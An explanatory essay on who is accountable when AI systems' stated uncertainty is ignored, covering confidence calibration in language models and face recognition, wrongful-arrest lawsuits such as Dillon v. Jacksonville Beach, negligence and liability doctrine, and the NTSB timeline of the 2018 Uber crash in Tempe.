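# Who answers when an AI system's stated uncertainty is ignored

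## How systems express uncertainty, and who can be made to answer

Many AI systems come with some sign of how likely their answers are to be wrong. Face recognition software returns a number beside each candidate photograph. The maker of a diagnostic tool publishes its error rate, and a chatbot may open a reply with "I am not certain". People then act on the answer by making an arrest, prescribing a drug or filing a brief in court. If the answer is wrong and someone is hurt, the sign of doubt becomes evidence of what each person involved knew, or could have known, before acting.

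Answering for a harm involves more than having caused it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a hospital and a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and sometimes punish it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines this with an older moral idea, that blame belongs to whoever caused a harm through faulty conduct. Ignoring a warning is an obvious candidate for faulty conduct, but several people may have contributed to ignoring it.

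### The forms uncertainty takes

Of these signals, a confidence score is the most specific to the case at hand, because it is a number attached to a single output to indicate the system's level of certainty. The number is not always a probability. Face recognition software, for example, produces a similarity score, which is the algorithm's measure of how alike two face images are. A score of 90 does not mean there is a 90% chance that both images show the same person.

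An error rate describes a whole system over many cases. For screening tools, an important one is the false discovery rate, the share of positive findings that are wrong. If a tool flags 200 scans as cancerous and 50 of them are healthy, the rate is 25%, but a doctor looking at one flagged scan still can't tell whether it is one of the 50. A general disclaimer, such as "outputs may contain errors", is the same for the best answer and the worst.

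Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also signal uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of signal. First, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Second, when asked, it will state how confident it is, as in "I am 80% sure". Third, its behaviour can indicate uncertainty, as when it hedges or refuses to answer. Users normally see only the text, so they depend on the wording even where the token probabilities are the better guide.

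Some systems act on their own uncertainty. They may abstain, which means refusing to answer when confidence is too low, or they may have to pass a case to a person when confidence falls below a set level, called the escalation threshold. Both methods depend on confidence being lower when an answer is more likely to be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on attributing text to authors by age. For three of them (Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok), higher confidence went with more mistakes, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have sent the ones more likely to be right. This was one narrow task, but a deployer who sets a threshold without testing it on the actual job risks the same problem.

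### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a system is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence should be right. The table uses invented figures for two systems, each with 100 outputs at three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right, well-calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 |
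| 80% | 100 | 80 | 58 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 70 |

Someone who acts on every 95% output will make 5 mistakes with the first system and 30 with the second, though both show the same confidence. Researchers often summarize this mismatch as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of outputs in each. The overconfident system has gaps of 15, 22 and 25 points, and its error is about 21 points. Its 95% outputs are still right more often than its 60% ones, so a supervisor could use the scores to decide which cases to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

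Real systems can show this mixture. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the mean probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Still, it solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89%, compared with two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. Unsolved mathematics is a harsh test, and the model chose the problems itself, so we can't assume the gap would be the same size in medicine or policing.

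Models' stated confidence is more reliable on easier material, but it varies more. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy, with overconfidence on some tasks, including logical reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best models matched a human volunteer on a score that rewards honest probabilities. Five did worse than someone would by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, the true chance of being right, for each guess.

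The same confidence score can mean different things on different systems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small chart-reading test by one author at a company. GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro gave 97.8 and was right 84.3% of the time. A hospital or police force could not have learned this kind of thing from the developers' public reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked those reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration figures in any of them.

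### Four ways the signal fails to guide the decision

Even a well-calibrated uncertainty signal helps only if it reaches the decision-maker in a usable form. It can fail in four ways: nobody shows it to the decision-maker, it is distorted on the way, the decision-maker sees it and overrides it, or it is too general to act on.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is an old example of operators not being shown a signal that the system had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that the plant's automatic system received readings of the cooling water in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

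Uncertainty can be lost when a colleague changes "possible match" to "match" in a report, or earlier, when a model's words express more confidence than its internal probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared two measures of confidence in four models. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 16 to 27 points, against 3 to 11 for figures that the researchers derived from the models' internal probabilities and then corrected. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a wider gap in small open models on a hard ten-option test, where stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the models' own token probabilities.

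A decision-maker who overrides a signal has seen it and acts as if it were absent. Sometimes this is recklessness, but often it is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire. Every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit, past a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Attention also fades during long spells of passive watching, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Experiments find that people trust a model less when it sounds unsure, but automation bias and fading attention can still lead them to disregard its warnings.

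Disclaimers and overall error rates are mostly too general to act on. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% expected accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developer can truthfully reply that some misses were expected. But the accuracy figure would have given the doctor no reason to check that particular patient again.

### The chain of actors and the ways each can answer

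At least four parties stand between the program and the harm, and each has a different kind of control over the uncertainty signal. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds the system. The deployer, such as a police force or hospital, puts it to use. A supervisor runs the work day to day, and the decision-maker (a detective, doctor, judge or driver) acts on the output.

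| Party | Control over the signal | Usual ways to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Computes the score, tests its calibration, writes the warnings | Product liability, negligence, regulatory penalties |
| Deployer | Chooses what staff see, sets the escalation threshold, trains staff | Negligence, regulatory penalties, claims against the state if it is a public body |
| Supervisor | Sets workload and routines, signs off decisions | Discipline, negligence, occasionally criminal charges |
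| Decision-maker | Reads the signal and acts | Negligence, professional discipline, criminal charges |

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes test what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin applies to AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a second check costs $200 and a wrong output would cost a patient $50,000. Skipping the check is reasonable at 99.9% confidence, where the expected loss is $50, but negligent at 95%, where it is $2,500.

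The arithmetic shows why calibration matters in court. If the screen displayed 99.9% and the true accuracy at that score was 95%, the doctor who skipped the check may have acted reasonably on the information available. The court would then ask whether the developer that produced the figure, or the deployer that never tested it, took enough care. Htin sees a limit to the formula when a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that no human eye can see. The clinician can hardly verify the tool's output, so B has no sensible value, and courts tend to reason backwards from the accident.

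Product liability holds a maker responsible for harm caused by a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness. A missing or inadequate warning can count as a defect. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes the obstacles to holding an AI developer liable this way: contract terms that cap or shift liability, disclaimers of warranty, and the defence that the user was at fault. A minority of American states bar an injured person who was even partly at fault from recovering anything, while courts elsewhere divide the damages by percentage of fault. The maker can also blame a human who was supposed to supervise the system.

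A person wronged by a police officer or a public hospital may also claim against the state, though rules that shield officials from suit often stand in the way. Criminal charges usually require a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness, so proof that the accused saw the warning can decide the case. Licensing bodies can discipline a lawyer or doctor whether or not a victim sues, and regulators can fine a company for breaking a duty, for example under the EU's AI Act.

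### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even with so many parties and so many routes, it is possible that no one will answer. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers made this more likely. She named four barriers: the problem of "many hands", excusing errors as "bugs", blaming the computer itself, and letting software companies own products without being liable for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since updated the argument.

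The problem of many hands arises at several levels. No one person in a company takes all the decisions about a product, separate teams write separate parts, and the software depends on other software and on hardware. So the people nearest to an accident are often not the people whose decisions led to it. Machine learning adds more parties, since a developer may start from a model that another company trained on data that a third collected. An overconfident score may come from the training data, the choice of model or a threshold set by the hospital, and each party can sincerely believe that the fault lies elsewhere. Bugs have also become easier to excuse, because a statistical error is a normal feature of the method, whereas an ordinary programming error looks like somebody's mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), following the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, lists three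 things that may be missing: someone to blame, someone able to explain the decision to those affected or to the public, and someone in a position to prevent the next harm.

Elish noticed that the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Early coverage of the Three Mile Island accident blamed human error, and only further down mentioned that the control rooms made it hard to see what was going on.

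Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The French investigators listed equipment and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

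Elish limits her claim to public perception of blame, not legal liability, and she offers a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, displayed an error indicating that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame went to the manufacturer. The operators had no way of knowing that the first dose had been delivered, and investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the press became interested. The pattern she describes has since become a common worry about AI in hospitals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends dangerous drugs and a nurse who takes the blame for not catching it.

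There is a serious case for blaming the person with the final say, such as a pilot or perhaps a nurse. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, and courts have upheld this for decades. The person with the final say is often the only one who sees the particular patient or suspect, accepted the authority knowingly, and holds a licence because the public relies on individual judgment. If signers could excuse themselves by blaming the software, they would have less reason to read before signing. Sánchez writes of military lawyers, analysts and fund managers that "each signs, and each answers for what they signed", but he concludes from this that signers need evidence they can check.

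The argument is sound to the extent that the decision-maker had control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the usual condition that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. A doctor who saw a specific, well-calibrated warning and had time to act on it should answer for the result. Where the deployer hid the score, or the only warning was a disclaimer on every page, a signature is much weaker evidence of responsibility. Automation bias is the hard case because the decision-maker had the information, but the deployer could have predicted that people would disregard it.

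### A formal account of the human in the loop

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about a system by requiring a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this as a person involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, and warns that regulators rarely settle what that person is there to do. The job might be to correct errors, slow things down, be held accountable, or merely supply a "warm body".

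Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to make the differences exact. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the reply. Here the outside source is the human. A question counts as a *real query* only if different replies can lead to different sets of possible outputs. This gives three designs:

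- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The human can let the program run or stop it.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, at the end, and the human's reply is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- Involved interaction has more than one, with no limit fixed beforehand (a Turing reduction).

When a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. Choosing among several routes is endpoint action, and working out the stops and priorities together with the program is involved interaction. A low confidence score is least useful under trivial monitoring, where it can only prompt a halt, and most useful under involved interaction.

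The paper pairs the designs with five places where things go wrong: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Its main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The car never showed this uncertainty, and the safety driver, who was looking down, got a first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form. That is too strong. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, but Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, as Htin reports.

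They claim that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between assigning responsibility and explaining the system. With endpoint action, it is easy to say who approved the output, but the machine's earlier work is hidden. Involved interaction makes that work partly visible, since every question reveals something about what the program is doing. But it also mixes the human's contributions with the machine's until no one can say which step caused a failure.

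The paper argues for this in prose rather than proving it as a theorem, and the argument depends a good deal on what "responsibility" means. Endpoint action makes it clear who signed, but not whether the signer deserves the blame, and in Elish's cases the obvious person to blame was the wrong one. An audit trail that records, as events happen, what the system output, what was shown and what the person then did should also soften the trade-off. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs of what an operator could see when approving a decision. Chiodo and colleagues reply that even with a record, the effect of each human input may stay unknown. This objection has some merit, because an investigator could rerun the program with one reply changed, but the program might then ask different questions, and nobody knows how the human would have answered them.

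British asbestos litigation is one precedent for dividing blame when several parties may have contributed to a harm. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after being exposed to asbestos under several employers, and no one could show which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Courts could divide the blame for an AI failure the same way, but they would need some measure of each party's share, and there is no obvious way to measure the contribution of a misleading confidence score as there is with years of exposure to asbestos.

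## Arrests based on face recognition scores

In 2015, undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they did not know. The sheriff's office ran a poor photograph of him through FACES, a face recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for police across the state. The algorithm returned Willie Allen Lynch as a low-confidence match. An analyst sent the officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history anyway, and told them he was probably the seller. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for another Florida man, Robert Dillon.

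Lynch said the match was false, and he wanted to see the other faces on the list. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, but an appeal court will overturn a conviction over missing evidence only if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. In December 2018 Florida's First District Court of Appeal upheld Lynch's conviction. The judges held that he could not show that the other faces resembled him, and that the jurors had compared the detectives' photograph with Lynch himself. The first reason is circular, since he needed the photographs to prove that he should have had them. The second is better, and nobody has shown that the match was wrong. Neither reason concerned the low score, so the court did not have to consider what the analyst should have done about it.

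### From a photograph to a warrant

A face recognition investigation usually goes through eight steps.

1. An officer supplies a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. Shadow, low resolution and a turned head each make the result less reliable, and together they do more damage.
2. The software finds the face, sometimes enhances it, and converts it into a numerical code called a template.
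3. It compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. Some products use a percentage, others a scale from zero to 1,000.
4. It returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, sometimes hundreds of them. At most one person on the list is the culprit, and not necessarily the first. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.
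5. An analyst compares the faces by eye and reports a name. Even professional examiners get about 30% of simulated tasks wrong, by the ACLU's figure.
6. A detective, who may work for a different agency, receives the name and looks for other evidence.
7. A witness looks at a photo lineup, in which the candidate appears among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent.
8. The detective swears an affidavit to get a warrant, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime.

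The judge is often the only independent check before an arrest, and normally knows only what the detective put in the affidavit. The affidavit may leave out the other candidates' scores and the quality of the image.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance of guilt

Photographs of identical twins can get a very high similarity score, while two photographs of the same man taken twenty years apart can get a low one. To turn a score into a probability that the match is correct, a detective would need to know how often innocent people's photographs reach that score and how many photographs the software searched.

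The FACES database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that each image shows a different person and that an innocent person's face scores 93 or more once in a million comparisons. One search would then produce about 38 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and also scores 93 or more, a person picked at random from the matches has only about a 1 in 39 chance of being the culprit.

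With N faces and a false-match rate of f, the chance that a match is the culprit is 1 / (1 + N × f). The table shows the results for 38.5 million faces, using invented error rates and assuming that the search finds the culprit.

| False-match rate at a score of 93 | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.9 | 21% |
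| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 72% |
| 1 in 500 million | 0.08 | 93% |

Most people's reading of "93%" would be correct only if the software wrongly matched two different people about once in 500 million comparisons. If the culprit has only an even chance of being in the database, the figure in the first row drops to about 1.3%.

These are the odds before any other evidence, and ordinary evidence can change them a great deal. Suppose the culprit lives near the scene, and a million of the photographs show local people. At one error in a million, about one innocent local will match, so a local who matches has roughly an even chance of being the culprit. The other 37 or so people falsely matched live elsewhere, so their addresses alone should rule them out.

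### Why a lineup repeats the error

A lineup is an independent test when the suspect came to police attention for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If he is innocent, he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who remembers the culprit has no special reason to choose him. Police often treat a lineup as an independent test of a face recognition match too, even though the software selected the suspect because he resembles the culprit.

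When face recognition software returns a false match, it has picked an innocent person out of millions for looking like the culprit. The police then choose lineup fillers who resemble that person, and the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the innocent person does. A witness with a good memory may therefore choose the innocent person. The ACLU describes this as the same error "surfacing twice".

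A lineup identification is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit. In a hypothetical case, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A positive identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by seven, which raises the 2.5% probability of guilt in the table to about 15%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the same identification raises the 2.5% only to about 3%.

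A photo lineup can still help clear a suspect if the witness chooses nobody. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The count doesn't show how often lineups go wrong, because a lineup that clears a suspect doesn't lead to a lawsuit. It probably also omits arrests in which the police never disclosed the face recognition search.

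### Dillon v. Jacksonville Beach

In August 2024 a deputy arrested Robert Dillon on an accusation of trying to lure a child under twelve from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach the previous November. Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. He sued in June 2026. The account that follows is his side of the case, from the ACLU's July pleading. Its claims are allegations, not findings, and his lawyers make some of them only "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but do not know them first-hand.

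An officer used his phone to photograph what the lawyers believe was a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to neighbouring agencies and asked for help identifying the man. The lawyers believe these were the phone pictures, although O'Connell had the footage itself.

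James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office, ran a search and emailed O'Connell the result. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe Walters did not mention the poor image, the number of candidates or their scores, or that the result was only a lead. Nothing indicates that O'Connell asked. The other scores could have helped him judge the match, because one face at 93 with the next at 60 would be a much better lead than forty faces between 91 and 94.

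O'Connell's department had a written policy, in force since April 2022, that classed FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". But the policy did not specify what such a determination required, how to assess an image, or what to tell a judge, so an officer could conclude that a lineup was enough.

In January 2024 a colleague showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The manager had been working that night but was busy, and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. No one showed the photographs to the girl.

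O'Connell applied for a warrant in July, after six months in which the file shows no activity. He put the 93% match in the affidavit, and wrote that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the software. According to Dillon's lawyers, he left out that:

- the manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away;
- licence plate readers in the county had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after;
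- Dillon had denied everything by phone, said he had never been to the town, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose;
- the image was poor, and department policy treated the result as a lead only.

The first omission is the most damaging, because the information left out came from the witness whose identification O'Connell was relying on. If she knew the man as a regular, he was very unlikely to live in Fort Myers. O'Connell could have tested this with older footage or the restaurant's mobile ordering records, but the lawyers believe he sought neither. The other omissions matter less, because plate readers miss cars, Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, and guilty people also deny things.

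In their public replies, the agencies have mostly held someone else responsible. The Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that whether to proceed is "solely their decision". The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, although his own sergeant had reported the 93% match. The Pinellas sheriff's office gave the fullest reply, in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). It called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false", described the system as "an investigative tool only", and put liability "solely" on any officer who made an arrest based on a result. The other two agencies told ABC News that they could not comment on the suit.

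The original June version of ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the July version does not. Its account of the search also does not identify the database that Walters used. If it was not FACES, the gap in the local policy was even wider, because that policy gave no guidance on any other system.

### What the detective must tell the judge

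Dillon's claim against O'Connell depends heavily on the omissions. Courts commonly treat important omissions in a similar way to false statements, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The Court allowed defendants to challenge a warrant if the officer had lied in the affidavit or shown reckless disregard for the truth, but not if the officer had only been careless. The judge removes the false statements and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. For omissions, the judge adds the missing facts back in and asks the same question.

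A federal judge in Kentucky recently applied similar reasoning to a face recognition match. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from suits for damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time.

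In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case or to grant immunity at this stage. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, he gave two main reasons. The Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and there was "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. Osorio also relied on the Florence department's own policy, which treated a match as only a lead. Such a policy may protect a department, but it also makes it harder for a detective to claim he didn't know that a match was only a lead.

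At this stage of the case, a judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the software alone or hid anything on purpose. Kilmer can raise immunity again after both sides have produced their evidence. Other trial courts do not have to follow the ruling, and it leaves open whether a city or a software company should pay anything.

It may also be of limited help to Dillon. O'Connell can argue that a witness who said she was certain corroborated the match. Dillon's lawyers will have to persuade the court that a lineup built around a match corroborates nothing, and that O'Connell was reckless and not merely mistaken. An officer who honestly believed that 93% meant near-certainty, because nobody had taught him otherwise, has a better defence than one who attended the training. Officers are therefore harder to sue when their department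 teaches them little about the scores, though their ignorance is then evidence against the department.

In *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, the police did not disclose their use of face recognition. This account comes from ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), which supports the defence. Police had footage of the killing, but it was too unclear to identify anyone. After five days without a suspect, they saw a man on neighbourhood cameras who they thought looked similar, and an intelligence centre searched for his face with Clearview AI's software. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. In the affidavit for a search of his home, the police wrote that the centre had identified him, but did not mention the software or the other people in the results.

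Officers found a handgun in the apartment, and the trial judge excluded it. In September 2025 an appeal court reversed that order because the judge had made no findings on whether the affidavit was deliberately or recklessly false. In January 2026 the judge found that it was and excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed again.

Nothing in that history shows that the software identified the wrong man. If the ruling stands, the prosecution loses its evidence, perhaps against a guilty defendant, and no officer faces a personal penalty. The risk of losing evidence gives police a strong reason to disclose their searches, but the victim's family would bear much of the harm.

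### Who pays when the match is wrong

Under federal civil rights law, a city is liable for its officer's violation only if the plaintiff can trace it to a policy or custom, or to a failure to train so serious that it amounts to "deliberate indifference". Dillon's lawyers argue that Jacksonville Beach must have known of the danger, citing the Lynch case and six wrongful arrests by other police forces that the press had reported before July 2024.

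These reports make ignorance hard to believe. But courts usually want a pattern of violations by the city's own staff, unless the need for training was obvious, as Dillon's lawyers argue it was. More cases have since come to light in the sheriff's office that ran Dillon's search. Its officers arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina and spent nearly three months in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the same office pursued another innocent man, whom it calls "Nick". Richardson's case became public too late to warn anyone before Dillon's arrest, but it could help the next person who sues.

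Detroit paid Robert Williams after its police arrested him in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. The Michigan State Police had run the face recognition search, and their report carried a notice in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest. A detective nevertheless built a lineup around Williams and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. Officers later admitted that the computer was wrong, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his case.

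In June 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000. Under the settlement, its police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They must also train officers in the technology's risks and review earlier cases in which they used it to obtain a warrant. The city paid the money, and the settlement did not establish fault. Williams did obtain a change in procedure that an award of damages against one detective would not have brought. Indiana has a similar rule on lineups, and at least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of face recognition.

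Angela Lipps, like Dillon, lives far from the police who sought her arrest. Officers arrested the Tennessee resident in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, and the city now faces a lawsuit over the arrest. When one force asks another to make an arrest, more people act without having seen the evidence. The deputy who came for Dillon told him that "it's all Jacksonville". Officers who carry out another agency's warrant in good faith are rarely liable if it looks valid, so any claim is usually against whoever requested the warrant.

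*Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) identifies police reliance on private security systems as one of the issues in a dispute in Reno, Nevada. An alert from a private system may lead to an arrest without review by a police analyst, and a department's policy on its own software may not cover such alerts. The city's liability would then depend largely on whether it taught officers to check them before acting.

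Analysts seldom have to answer for these arrests, but Dillon has sued Walters personally over the way he reported the score. O'Connell decided what to do with the score, but Walters ran the search and was in a better position to know what else it had returned.

### The "lead only" defence

Neither Dillon nor Williams sued a software developer, and Osorio's suit is against the detective. A developer that was sued would probably point to its warnings, such as the disclaimer on Clearview's website that its results are not admissible in court. Pinellas County, a public body that had given at least 196 agencies access to FACES by 2022, makes much the same argument.

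There are good arguments for this view. The warning is true, and it goes to trained professionals with investigative powers that a software company lacks. Only the police could have known that the man at the McDonald's was a regular customer. It is also hard to call a false match a defect, because the software is meant to find similar faces and it found one.

The defence is weaker if the complaint is about how the software presents its results. People tend to read a percentage as a probability, and by 2024 any developer could have known that detectives were treating matches as identifications. Developers could easily drop the percent sign, show how many other faces scored nearly as high, and reject very poor images. A "lead only" warning, like the disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, doesn't help a detective see that a particular match is bad.

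The warning also has to reach the person who acts on the score. In Dillon's account, it stayed in policies and training materials while the score was sent on by email. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) connects police use of AI with agnotology, the study of how ignorance comes about. The idea fits this case well, since each person in the chain passed on less than he knew. Attaching the warning and the full candidate list to every result would help, and would leave a record for a court. But the detective in Williams's case went ahead even though the report itself carried the warning in capitals.

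Detroit's present rule forbids the step detectives were using to turn leads into identifications, so it does not depend on anyone reading a notice. A department that copied the rule would still have to define what counts as independent evidence. Phone location data or a payment record would qualify, but a second witness looking at the same six photographs would not.

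## Crashes of partly automated cars

A detective has days or weeks to check a doubtful match, but the driver of a partly automated car has only seconds to respond to a warning, if the car gives one. Engineers distinguish driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout, from automated driving, in which the car drives itself within set limits. Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was a prototype for automated driving, but Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes. Her duties were therefore much like those of a Tesla owner using Autopilot.

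### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as Uber's modified Volvo approached at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

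| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
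| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changes of label did so much damage because after each one the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. With no history to show movement, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted, the software relied on how such objects typically move, so it predicted that a bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane. It had no typical behaviour to use for an object labelled "other". It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

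Uber's software registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of objects that were standing still or travelling alongside the car. The NTSB gives no confidence scores for the labels, but several changes within three seconds are themselves a sign of uncertainty. These changes made the software less likely to predict a collision, whereas a cautious design would have slowed the car until the label settled.

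The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, known as action suppression, before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. During the pause the software could check the hazard and the driver could take over, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because Uber had designed it to do so only when braking could prevent a crash, not just make it less severe.

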